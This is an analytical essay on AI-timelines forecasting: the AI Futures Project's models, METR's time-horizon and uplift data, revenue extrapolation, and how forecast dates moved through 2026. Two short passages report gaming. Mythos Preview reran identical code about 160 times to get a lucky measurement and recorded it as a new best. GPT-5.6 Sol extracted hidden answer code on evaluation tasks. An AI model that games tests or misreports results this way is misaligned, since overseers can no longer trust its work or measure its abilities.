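The five-year delay also overstates the effect of the new structure. Corrections to time-horizon-extension had already delayed Lifland's median by 27 months, so a little under half of the delay would probably have happened if the project had only repaired the old model.

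Lifland moved his own forecast for an automated coder to mid-2032, about a year and a half after the model's median, to allow for undiscovered mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. He had made a similar adjustment in April 2025, and the later corrections had justified it. This time he made a smaller allowance for mistakes because the project had tested the new model more thoroughly.

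### How far the date depends on *d*

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Kwa, reports that changing *d* alone can move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The table shows the results of similar changes other people tried in the online version of the model.

| Change to the inputs | Automated coder arrives |
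|---|---|
| A reader sets *d* to 1 | 2042 |
| One of the forecasters sets *d* to 0.99 | January 2040 |
| The same forecaster instead lengthens the doubling time to 9.5 months | December 2039 |
| Kokotajlo sets *d* to 1 and keeps his other inputs | 2034 |
| Kokotajlo also shortens the doubling time to about 4 months | 2030 |

The dates for *d* = 1 differ because people combined it with different values for the other inputs, including the required horizon. Kokotajlo's result is five years later than his usual one. In reply to Kwa, he pointed out that the model also allows values above 1, which could delay the date indefinitely. He also said nobody should put much weight on his figure because it depends on other subjective inputs.

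In the simulation, *d* can add two decades to the forecast, compared with about four years in the rough calculation above. That calculation assumed that effective compute would keep growing at its recent pace. In the simulation, growth in computing power and staff slows from around 2030, so any doublings left by then take much longer. A higher requirement also flattens the automation curve, because the curve starts at today's share of tasks and reaches 100% only at a higher level of effective compute. AI then does less of the coding at any given level of effective compute and speeds up research less.

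The reader who got 2042 showed the result to titotal, who was reluctant to also critique the new model in detail. titotal asked for it to be tested against actual data, and thought METR's plain exponential had held up better since publication than the superexponential forecast. Testing the model is a reasonable request, but time-horizon data cannot yet determine the value of *d*, for the same reason that they could not distinguish between the earlier curves.

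A subtler objection in the discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* is that *d* perhaps should not affect the date at all. The main arguments for a *d* below 1 concern how a given improvement in AI shows up on METR's scale, and do not imply that AI will improve any sooner. Suppose a forecaster believes that an automated coder needs a certain amount of effective compute, and then learns that horizons will rise steeply before AI reaches that amount. The forecaster might sensibly conclude that a long horizon is less impressive than it had seemed, rather than that the automated coder will come earlier.

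The reply was that a very long horizon is direct evidence that an AI can replace human coders, which is why the forecasters use it to set the requirement. That defence is fair only if they are confident about the horizon an automated coder needs, and they are not, since Lifland and Kokotajlo had given very different figures. Kokotajlo came close to making the objection himself. When he set *d* to 1, he doubted that he should keep the same required horizon, because a different growth curve implies a different understanding of what a horizon means. If the two inputs should move together, changing *d* alone exaggerates the uncertainty in the date, but the model has no rule for how far the required horizon should move.

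### METR's simpler model

Kwa's alternative has 8 parameters, against the 33 he counted in the AI Futures Model. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes it as one researcher's simplified version of that model. Kwa left out time horizons altogether and directly estimated the share of AI research that AI can do. He spent about 15 hours on the work. The model consists of two equations:

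$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{N}{1-f}\right)^{a} C^{\,c}\, S^{1-\beta}, \qquad f = \sigma\big(v\,[\log(CS) - \log E_{\text{half}}]\big)$$

*N* is human labour, *C* is computing power, and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents *a* and *c* set how much labour and computing power contribute. β again represents ideas becoming harder to find. *E*<sub>half</sub> is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and *v* sets how quickly the share rises from there.

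The fraction *N*/(1 − *f*) represents people concentrating on the tasks AI cannot do. At 50% automation, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour, and at 99% it gets a hundred times as much. AI's speed does not affect the result, because Kwa assumes AI is always faster than people at the tasks it can do. Progress on one task also cannot make up for a lack of progress on another, so the slowest human work limits the overall pace.

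Kwa based the inputs on other forecasts and asking around. He put *f* at 25% to 50% in January 2026, with software efficiency growing fivefold a year. Computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and then more slowly, while human labour doubles every year until 2029 and grows by 10% a year after that. Going from 50% to 73% automation takes between a 4.5-fold and a 67-fold increase in effective compute.

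The forecast can be checked quickly using middle values for the parameters. Moving from 37.5% to 99% automation would take about a two-million-fold increase in effective compute. Effective compute grows 13-fold a year at first (five times 2.6), and at that rate the increase would take between five and six years, ending in late 2031. Kwa's simulation gives a median in 2032, in the middle of the year in one part of the METR note and towards the end in another. AI's growing help and the slowdown in other inputs evidently nearly cancel out.

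In most runs, research output reaches 300 to 3,000 times its starting level by 2035. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. The two inputs that matter most are *v* and β. Setting β to 0.9, near the top of its range, still gives 2034, so a median after 2036 would require both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns.

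Several of Kwa's choices favour later dates. He allows no superexponential growth in ability, no complete automation and no substitution between tasks. However, his formula favours earlier dates by letting extra computing power make up for scarce labour without limit. He argues that this hardly affects the result, because the ratio of labour to computing power changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period.

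One of the AI Futures Model's authors thought Kwa's simulation gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040, and Kwa agreed that his overall view was more uncertain. Removing *d* narrows the spread of dates, but *v* includes part of the same uncertainty. Both parameters describe how much an increase in effective compute will advance the automation of research, and nobody has measured either at high levels of automation. Kwa also could not test his model by running it backwards, because AI did very little of the research before 2025.

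#### Why 99% automation is not an automated coder

Kwa's 2032 date is only loosely comparable to the AI Futures Project's dates for an automated coder. He thought of his model as forecasting roughly that kind of milestone, but his measure covers all of AI research, including the judgement needed to choose experiments, while an automated coder only has to write code. His 99% target is harder in that respect.

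In another respect it is easier, because people still do the last 1%. Suppose a company in Kwa's model has reached 99% automation and must give up either its AI or its staff. If it gave up the AI, its staff would have to cover every task, and each task would get a hundredth of the human labour that the hardest tasks had been getting. Research would stop altogether if it gave up the staff, because nobody would do the remaining 1% and no other work can replace it. The company would therefore keep its staff, which means it does not have an automated coder. It never gets one in this model, because *f* approaches 100% without reaching it.

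The AI Futures Model avoids this result through its 105% ceiling, which Kwa considered somewhat arbitrary. With that ceiling, AI can do every coding task once the underlying S-curve has reached just over 95% of its height. With a ceiling of 101%, the curve would have to reach 99%. The required time horizon fixes the effective compute at which full automation happens, so the ceiling affects the date only indirectly, by changing how much AI helps before then.

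Kwa also argued that even rough estimates of that help count against the late dates that come from setting *d* to 1. He calculated that if AI could do at most 20% of the work at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, a continued rise at that rate would bring 95% automation when the time horizon reached about 14 years. That is far below Lifland's 125 years and implies a date before about 2045. The forecaster who replied thought there was too little evidence about current speedups, or about the curve they follow, to support the calculation. The result does depend heavily on the starting estimate. If AI could already do 30% of the work at the start of 2025, the share was rising less than half as fast.

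## Forecasting from coding speedup and company revenue

Through the first half of 2026, the forecasters were using a model whose predicted date depended heavily on two inputs nobody could measure, *d* and the time horizon an automated coder needs. They kept it because they had nothing better. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead still called METR's trend the best individual piece of evidence about when AI will automate coding (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). But in the discussion of that update, one of them wrote that a solid trend in how much AI speeds up programmers would be "significantly better than the METR trend", and that revenue might work too.

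The full model needs an estimate of how much effective compute an automated coder requires. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* began estimating this from coding uplift and the leading AI company's revenue, as well as from time horizons. The forecasters prefer coding uplift because they are less uncertain about what uplift corresponds to an automated coder than about what time horizon does, and because the forecast date then depends less on whether growth is superexponential.

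Uplift also has the advantage of measuring real work. An engineer whose AI fails at a vague or messy job gets no faster, so uplift already reflects the difficulties that METR's tidy tasks leave out. Those difficulties seem to be large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal research work. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons double every 4.5 months, a factor of 33 is nearly two years of progress.

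### Three inputs and a date

In its simplest form the new method is one line of arithmetic. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so the help itself is the uplift minus 1, and the forecasters assume that this quantity grows exponentially. (It is also the quantity Lifland had meant to interpolate in the April 2025 model.) The wait for an automated coder is then

$$t = T \times \log_2\left(\frac{u_{\text{AC}}-1}{u_0-1}\right)$$

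where *u*₀ is today's uplift, *u*<sub>AC</sub> is the uplift when an automated coder arrives, and *T* is the doubling time of the uplift minus 1.

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2x in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months for the uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20x at the automated coder. The uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.25 doublings or about 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028. The table shows how the wait changes with the starting uplift and the doubling time.

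| Uplift now | Months if uplift − 1 doubles every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 31 | 44 | 62 |
| 1.2x | 23 | 33 | 46 |
| 1.5x | 18 | 26 | 37 |
| 2x | 15 | 21 | 30 |
| 4x | 9 | 13 | 19 |

The 20x threshold is based on the full model, which gives 32x in the median case. The forecasters lowered this figure because the model does not account for AIs doing some coding tasks less efficiently than people. Using 32x would add less than four months to the forecast.

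A reader of the August update asked how any speedup could show that a company would be willing to fire its programmers. Strictly, it couldn't, for the same reason that 99% automation in Kwa's model falls short of an automated coder. By the full model's formula, unlimited AI labour on 98% of coding tasks would make coding about 19 times as fast, but the company would still need programmers for the rest. A measured speedup of 20x therefore wouldn't be enough to identify an automated coder. The 20x threshold is roughly the speedup the full model produces when AI becomes able to do the last tasks. The forecast date depends fairly little on this choice, since raising the threshold to 100x adds only a year.

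Lifland and Brendan Halstead, a colleague at the AI Futures Project, supplied their own values for the three inputs, Halstead for the first time. Lifland thought uplift grows more slowly than the survey evidence suggests, and Kokotajlo's 5 months is partly a concession to him. Halstead's version of the full model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident, so he cut the figures to 60% and 80%. After such adjustments, Halstead's median was about a year later than Kokotajlo's, and Lifland's was about two years later. Changing the starting uplift from 2x to 1.2x also makes a difference of about a year.

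### Timing developers with and without AI

The best-controlled evidence gives the lowest estimates of coding speedup. In METR's first experiment, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. METR began a second experiment that August with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers listed more than 800 tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for.

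This time METR (2026) found that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. Kokotajlo's range of 1.04x to 1.2x comes from these two results. Both confidence intervals include zero effect, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

METR considers the data unreliable and probably biased downwards. Many developers would not take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand. Leaving out even a few such tasks can noticeably lower the measured speedup. If eight out of ten equally long tasks go 1.04 times as fast with AI and the other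 two go ten times as fast, the overall speedup is about 1.27x, but an experiment that leaves out those two will measure 1.04x. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, which made their hours hard to count.

Kokotajlo treated 1.04x as roughly a lower bound, which is reasonable given the direction of the bias. But the simple model is very sensitive to errors when uplift is low. Measuring 1.04x instead of 1.2x moves the date by almost a year, and at an uplift of 1 or below the formula gives no date. Once uplift is near 2x, an error of 0.2 moves the date by only a month or two. The method therefore improves as AI becomes more useful, but that usefulness also makes experiments like METR's harder to run.

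### Asking people how much faster they are

Surveys give much higher figures. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 engineers, researchers, academics and founders how AI affected their work. The median answer was that AI made them 3 times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. Value is the better measure for forecasting AI research, because the speed figure can include work people would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour that would once have taken days, without improving the project much.

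The same people put the value multiplier at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026. These estimates imply that the multiplier minus 1 doubled about every seven months. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, that rate would delay an automated coder to early 2029. They expected much slower growth over the following year, to only 2.5x by March 2027. However, few of them worked at leading AI companies, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

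Kokotajlo's faster figure is based on Anthropic's surveys of its own staff. For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, only seven researchers spent over two hours trying the model on their own work. Six of them estimated their productivity gains, giving 15%, 20%, 20%, 30%, 40% and about 100%, with a median of 25%, or 1.25x. In April 2026 Anthropic asked technical staff (about 130 people, according to METR) how much more productive Claude Mythos Preview made them compared with using no AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of around 4x.

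Going from 1.25x to 4x multiplies the help by 12, which is about three and a half doublings in seven months, or one every two months. Because Mythos Preview was well above the long-term trend in Anthropic's benchmark scores, the AI Futures Project then changed the model's date to when the trend would have reached its score. This stretches the interval to about a year and the doubling time to 3.5 months. The correction makes sense for working out how uplift depends on capability, but it is more doubtful in a model that extrapolates by calendar time, because it assumes that progress will fall back to its old pace.

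The comparison is also between a median and a geometric mean. Using the geometric mean of the six earlier answers, 1.35x, changes the doubling time by only about 15%. The choice of baseline matters more. In a larger survey, taken when Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were the best models available, Anthropic staff reported a productivity gain of about 50%. Starting from 1.5x in May 2025, when those models came out, the doubling time is about four months, or about six with the same allowance for Mythos Preview. Kokotajlo's estimate of 5 months lies between the two.

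#### What does "4x" mean?

Greenblatt did not believe the 4x figure. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he complained that Anthropic had published neither the question nor how long people spent answering it, and that a 4x productivity gain could mean several things. It could mean that AI is worth as much to the company as having staff who do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. It could also mean that AI is worth as much as having four times as many staff, which is a much smaller gain, since four times as many engineers only make coding twice as fast in the AI Futures Model. Or it could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, which includes work, such as dashboards, that people did only because AI made it easy.

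On the first meaning, Greenblatt guessed about 1.55x for all work at Anthropic and 1.75x for research engineering. Kokotajlo cites a private estimate from him of 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole. Greenblatt also thought well-informed Anthropic employees would give a figure closer to 1.5x than 4x. If he came to believe in a real 4x, his median estimate of the wait for an automated coder would fall from 4 years to about 1.3, mostly because it would mean AI was already more advanced than he had thought.

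Anthropic did not treat its staff as four times as fast either. It estimated that AI was making overall progress less than twice as fast, partly because promising ideas still need computing power to test. It also estimated that doubling the pace would require an uplift about ten times larger, while Greenblatt thought about 5x would be enough. In a separate survey of 18 employees, only one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Anthropic also followed up early reports that the model had made major research contributions on its own, and found that each contribution was smaller than people had first thought, or different in kind.

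#### Which inputs does exaggeration affect?

Kokotajlo accepted that Anthropic's staff probably exaggerate, but argued that this affects the growth rate only if the exaggeration is growing. He is right if they inflate the gain by a constant factor. If they always report twice the true gain, for example, the doubling time is unaffected, but the true starting point is one doubling lower, so the automated coder arrives five months later than the surveys suggest. If they overstate the gain by a fixed amount, true growth is faster than reported, because subtracting the same amount from both answers shrinks the small early gain proportionally more. In METR's first experiment, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their time by 40 percentage points, which is more than the entire gain the six Anthropic researchers reported.

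But there are good reasons to think exaggeration has grown. Agents make it easy to produce things nobody badly needed, so the gap between speed and value can widen each year. If the true gain had risen from 1.25x to only 2x by April 2026, the doubling time with the forecasters' correction would be about six months instead of 3.5. METR's employees, who know the research on overestimation best, reported the smallest gains of any group in its survey, though they may be overcorrecting. METR recommends asking managers what their staff's work is worth, and Greenblatt would ask people who understand exactly what the question means. Either would be cheap for an AI company to do, and forecasters might learn more from better answers than from another year of time-horizon data.

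### Evidence from code and from benchmarks

Two newer pieces of evidence don't rely on people's estimates of their own speed. Epoch AI examined the work of 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's public coding tool. It had three AI models estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, then added up the hours for each person and day. In the second quarter of 2025, 2% of the contributors' working days contained work estimated to take more than 24 hours without AI. The share was about 1% at the end of that year, 5% in the first quarter of 2026 and 8% in the second.

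A rise that steep in six months is consistent with a fast-growing uplift. It doesn't show how large the uplift is, because without AI these engineers would have built less or built something else, and the AI judges' estimates typically differed from one another by a factor of 2.5.

In November 2026 METR published a study of Anthropic based on eleven weeks of interviews and internal data. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, Anthropic's combined benchmark score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about benchmark difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. It also concluded that faster growth in training compute could not explain the change,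 but the public version of the report omits the evidence for this.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR to mean that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. This is a much stronger claim than a labour uplift of 1.7x. In Greenblatt's formula, two-thirds of AI progress comes from algorithms, and algorithmic progress rises with labour speed to the power 0.55, so researchers would have to work about 3.7 times as fast to speed up overall progress that much. Other exponents he found plausible give labour uplifts from 2.8x to 11x. Kokotajlo's inputs from August imply only about 2.5x by November. If METR is right, Anthropic's staff may have been exaggerating less than its critics assumed, or the actual uplift may have since risen to match their claims. With an uplift of 3.7x in November and Kokotajlo's doubling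 time unchanged, the simple model gives an automated coder around January 2028, four months earlier than before.

### Fitting the full model to the speedup

The simple version ignores changes in the growth of computing power, staff and AI's own help with research. The AI Futures Project therefore also uses uplift to calibrate the full model, which calculates coding labour from the share of tasks AI can do. That calculation requires three estimates: how much AI speeds up coding today, how difficulty is distributed across coding tasks, and how capable AI must be to do them all.

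When the forecasters use time horizons or revenue, they set the capability of an automated coder directly. When they use uplift, they infer that capability from how fast uplift is growing now. Growth should be fast if AI takes over tasks quickly as it improves, and slow if a long tail of hard tasks holds people back. Only one automation curve matches both today's uplift and its growth rate, and the forecasters read the capability of an automated coder off that curve.

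In this version, uplift grows roughly exponentially for a long time, then faster near the end because the automation curve's ceiling is above 100%. The share of tasks left to people therefore reaches zero at a definite point, and its last halvings, each of which speeds up coding, come at shorter and shorter intervals. Kokotajlo's version of the full model, which combines all three methods, gives a date around the end of 2027, roughly five months earlier than the simple extrapolation does.

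Halstead suggested that the end might instead be slower, because AI could increasingly be limited by its honesty and judgement rather than its technical skill. While optimising a program, Mythos Preview ran about 160 further experiments, mostly on identical code, to get a lucky measurement, and recorded an outlier as a new best. Engineers have to check the work of such a system however well it codes. The current trend already includes this problem, but if reliability improves more slowly than skill, people will remain necessary for longer than the trend implies.

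### Extrapolating revenue

The third method starts from the idea that customers pay for what AI can do. An early version appears in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*: extrapolate AI revenue until it makes up most of the world's economic output. The August version stops much sooner, at the revenue the leading AI developer might have when it first builds an automated coder. It relates revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks:

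$$R = R_0 \times 10^{\,(I-I_0)/15}$$

*R* is annualised revenue, *I* is the index, and *R*₀ and *I*₀ are their current values. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index. The index was 161 in August and rising by 15 points a year, so this amounts to tenfold growth a year, which Anthropic had sustained for several years. Because revenue depends on the index rather than the date, the model can slow revenue growth when data-centre construction slows, or speed it up when AI starts to improve itself.

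The forecasters expected revenue growth to slow soon, and their median estimate of the current rate was five- to sevenfold a year. At that rate, doubling the revenue they associate with an automated coder delays its forecast arrival by four or five months.

This revenue figure is a guess, and the definition of an automated coder doesn't determine it. In April, one of the forecasters had suggested that it would be telling if revenue from coding AI passed the combined income of all software engineers. But an automated coder could exist well before customers adopted it, especially if the company kept it in-house, as Anthropic did when it initially withheld Mythos Preview from most customers. Revenue also depends on the share of its computing power a company uses to serve customers and on the margin it charges, and the formula includes neither. Even if both stayed constant, revenue might not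 be an exponential function of the index.

Tracking the leading company's revenue adds another distortion. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noted that Anthropic drove the apparent acceleration in revenue and might slow to the growth rate of the whole field now that it had caught up with OpenAI. A company can grow tenfold by taking customers from a rival, and such growth is weak evidence of how close AI is to replacing programmers.

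### Does agreement between the methods count as evidence?

The forecasters combined the three methods in a mixture, giving most weight to uplift. Time horizons are easier to measure than uplift, but the forecasters know less about what horizon a superhuman coder would need, and they expect the trend to be less regular. Revenue is also easy to observe, but it measures coding ability less directly.

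All three methods gave similar dates, which surprised the forecasters. Kokotajlo was "struck" by the agreement because he had guessed the inputs without working out the results in his head. He took it as some reason to be more confident. But the forecasters acknowledged that they might have unknowingly chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, and that Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift inputs.

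The agreement between the three methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same three people chose every input and the same impressions influenced their choices. In April, for example, Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Each method also supplies only one number to the same full model, so an error in how that model treats computing power or research would shift all three dates together.

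Rapid growth also makes it easy for forecasts to agree. At sixfold growth a year, an automated coder that requires ten times today's revenue is 15 months away, and one that requires a hundred times today's revenue is 31 months away. Kokotajlo's simple uplift model gives 21 months, so almost any guess in that tenfold range would have seemed to roughly agree with it. The dates are therefore robust to bad guesses about thresholds, as long as growth continues at its recent pace. They are not robust if growth in all three changes at once, which is likely, since the same AI systems drive all of them.

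Coding speedup and revenue have also differed in how closely they matched AI 2027's predictions. The AI blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the project's own grading, speedup had reached only 17% of what AI 2027 had predicted for that point, while revenue had reached 80%. Revenue later overtook the prediction. Two measures that diverge this much over a year can still give the same forecast date, but only because the forecasters chose a separate threshold for each.

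In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making overall progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November. METR's estimate for Anthropic provided a test within three months. If that estimate is right, all three methods' forecasts were too slow.

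## How the forecast dates have moved and how events compare

In November 2026, five days after METR published its findings on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues brought their dates forward again. They all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development much. This milestone is harder to reach than the automated coder, because a company would have to prefer relying on the system alone to employing the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

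The table lists the medians published since April 2025. SC stands for superhuman coder, AC for automated coder and SAR for superhuman AI researcher. An overall view is the median a forecaster gives after adjusting the model's output.

| Date | Milestone | Kind of median | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | SC | Model (time-horizon-extension) | – | August 2027 | Jurkovic 2027 |
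| April 2025 | SC | Model (benchmarks-and-gaps) | – | December 2028 | Jurkovic 2027, FutureSearch January 2032 |
| April 2025 | SC | Overall view | – | 2030 | Jurkovic 2028, FutureSearch November 2033 |
| May 2025 | SC | Model (time-horizon-extension, revised) | – | February 2029 | – |
| May 2025 | SC | Model (benchmarks-and-gaps, revised) | – | March 2030 | – |
| December 2025 | SC | Model (time-horizon-extension, bug fixed) | – | November 2029 | – |
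| December 2025 | AC | Model (replacement) | – | late 2030 | – |
| December 2025 | AC | Overall view | late 2029 | early to mid-2032 | – |
| April 2026 | AC | Overall view | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | AC | Overall view, no deliberate slowdown | November 2027 | January 2030 | Halstead January 2029 |
| November 2026 | SAR | Overall view, no deliberate slowdown | 2027 | 2027 | Halstead 2027 |

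An AI that can replace a company's whole research staff can also replace its programmers, so the last row implies that Lifland's median for the automated coder is 2027 or earlier. In August, his 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Three months later, his median was close to the early end of that range.

### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

According to the AI Futures Project, in 2018 Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence was roughly 2070, and by the end of 2022 it was 2027. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021 and 2031 in April 2025.

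During the rest of 2025 the dates moved later. Lifland moved his to 2033 in July, after corrections to the model and METR's finding that AI had slowed experienced developers down. He moved it to 2035 in November, when he saw early results from the replacement model. Kokotajlo's date was 2028 in April, and he moved it to the end of 2029 in August after discussing GPT-5 with Greenblatt. Greenblatt had thought much larger training runs might produce a 50% time horizon of 8 hours by then, but GPT-5's was a little over 2 hours. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median was December 2030.

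In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier, having previously moved them later. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had released a new version of its time-horizon measurements that showed a faster trend, and Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had continued the pace of progress seen since 2024. Kokotajlo therefore shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5.

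Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months if each doubling takes four months, so most of his 18-month shift must have come from the faster trend and the other changes. He and Lifland also gave some weight to the sales of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. They gave a little weight to some AI company researchers' continued insistence that automated research was close.

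The August changes were smaller. Kokotajlo moved his forecast another seven months or so earlier, and Lifland moved his about six months earlier. Their forecasts remained roughly two years apart, as they had been since December, even though both men were looking at the same data.

### Why the rows are hard to compare

Lifland's overall median for a superhuman coder was 2030 in April 2025. His overall median of January 2030 in August 2026 was for an automated coder, an easier milestone that his inputs to the replacement model place roughly a year earlier. His forecast for a superhuman coder was therefore probably still later in August 2026 than when AI 2027 came out.

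The assumptions about politics also changed. The overall views of April 2025 allowed for wars, recessions and government intervention. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project decided that all its forecasts would assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. Its documentation had previously implied some allowance for deliberate slowdowns, but the forecasters had not thought much about the question, and some had been assuming no slowdowns. Dropping an allowance for delay can only make a forecast date earlier, so the new rule may account for part of the change between April and August, though nobody recorded how much.

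### What newspapers got wrong in January 2026

When the replacement model came out, several newspapers reported that the AI Futures Project had postponed its AI 2027 prediction. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The project responded with a list of errors in the coverage.

The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror wrongly implied that the authors were once confident that a milestone would arrive in 2027. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared 2027, the old *most likely* year, with the date the new model gives when every input is set to its median. These four papers also attributed the new date to Kokotajlo, although the project's website was showing Lifland's inputs by default, which give later dates than his.

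Comparing medians with medians gives a smaller change. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for general intelligence moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. If 2028 and 2031 mean the middle of those years, Kokotajlo's median moved back by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. The papers were right that the forecasts had moved later, but they measured the change from the wrong date.

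The project acknowledged that the mistake was easy to make because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new most likely year. It changed the website to show Kokotajlo's inputs first. By April, both men's medians for general intelligence had moved earlier again, by about a year and a half.

### Time horizons since April 2025

METR's newer measurements are the most direct test of the April 2025 curves. The table compares these measurements with three simple extrapolations that start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon of about an hour in early March 2025. None of the three includes AI's help with research, which would raise the forecast's two curves.

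| Model | Released | METR's 50% horizon in hours (95% interval) | If doublings take 7 months | If they take 4.5 months | If each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2.7 (1.3 to 5.8) | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 (1.8 to 20.4) | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 14 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
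| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 (5 to 40) | 4.8 | 11 | 17 |

The results for late 2025 are ambiguous. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR called an on-trend improvement on GPT-5, was close to the slow seven-month curve. Claude Opus 4.5, released the same month, was above all three curves, but its wide interval includes them all.

The forecast, however, used 80% horizons, and on that measure the best AIs reached only about half an hour by the end of 2025. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from 15 minutes, it would have reached about 35 minutes by November. On the forecast's two curves it would have reached about an hour, so AI was about one doubling behind the forecast.

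A LessWrong user, tdko, had noticed the shortfall as soon as METR tested GPT-5. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, while the curve on the AI 2027 website reached 4 hours by the end of 2025. tdko did not see how any model could close the gap in the time left, and none did. tdko took the shortfall as strong evidence against the superexponential model. It was strong evidence against the graph, but a bug made the graph rise too fast in 2025. The actual model's prediction was wrong by a factor of about two.

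Horizons then grew much faster in 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the new results, puts the pace at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months. It also notes that the 50% and 80% horizons, which used to rise together, had begun to separate. Lifland's theory predicts a widening gap as AIs get better at long tasks. A friend of the post's author suggested instead that noise had inflated the latest 50% figures.

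The estimates may be noisy because METR was running out of hard tasks. When METR (2026) introduced version 1.1 of its measurements in January, it had enlarged the set of tasks but still had relatively few that the newest models could not do, so success or failure on a handful of tasks can move the estimate a long way. The 2025 and 2026 rows also come from different versions of the test. The record is incomplete too, because METR lacks the capacity to test every release, as it says on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

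GPT-5.6 Sol raised a different problem by cheating on some tasks. On one, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives the 11.3 hours in the table. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR also thinks the amount of cheating depends partly on how the instructions are worded.

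The two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by more than four and a half doublings. At four months per doubling, that is a year and a half of progress, about as much as the forecasters moved their dates in April 2026. The measurements therefore fit the faster pace better than METR's original seven months, at least for 50% horizons, but we can't tell from them whether doublings are getting shorter.

### How fast is reality moving compared with the story?

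The AI Futures Project also checks AI 2027's predictions against events. For each prediction it can measure, it estimates how fast real progress has been compared with the story, then combines the results. For example, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was about 64% when the story came out, and by tdko's reading the story predicted 85% by the end of August 2025. The actual score that month was about 75%, a gain of 11 points out of a predicted 21, or roughly half the story's pace.

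In April 2026 the combined figure was about 65%. In August the AI Futures Project put it at 70% to 90%, depending on which predictions it included and how it combined them. To turn a pace into a date, it stretches the story's timetable:

$$\text{arrival} = \text{April 2025} + \frac{\text{months the story takes}}{\text{pace}}$$

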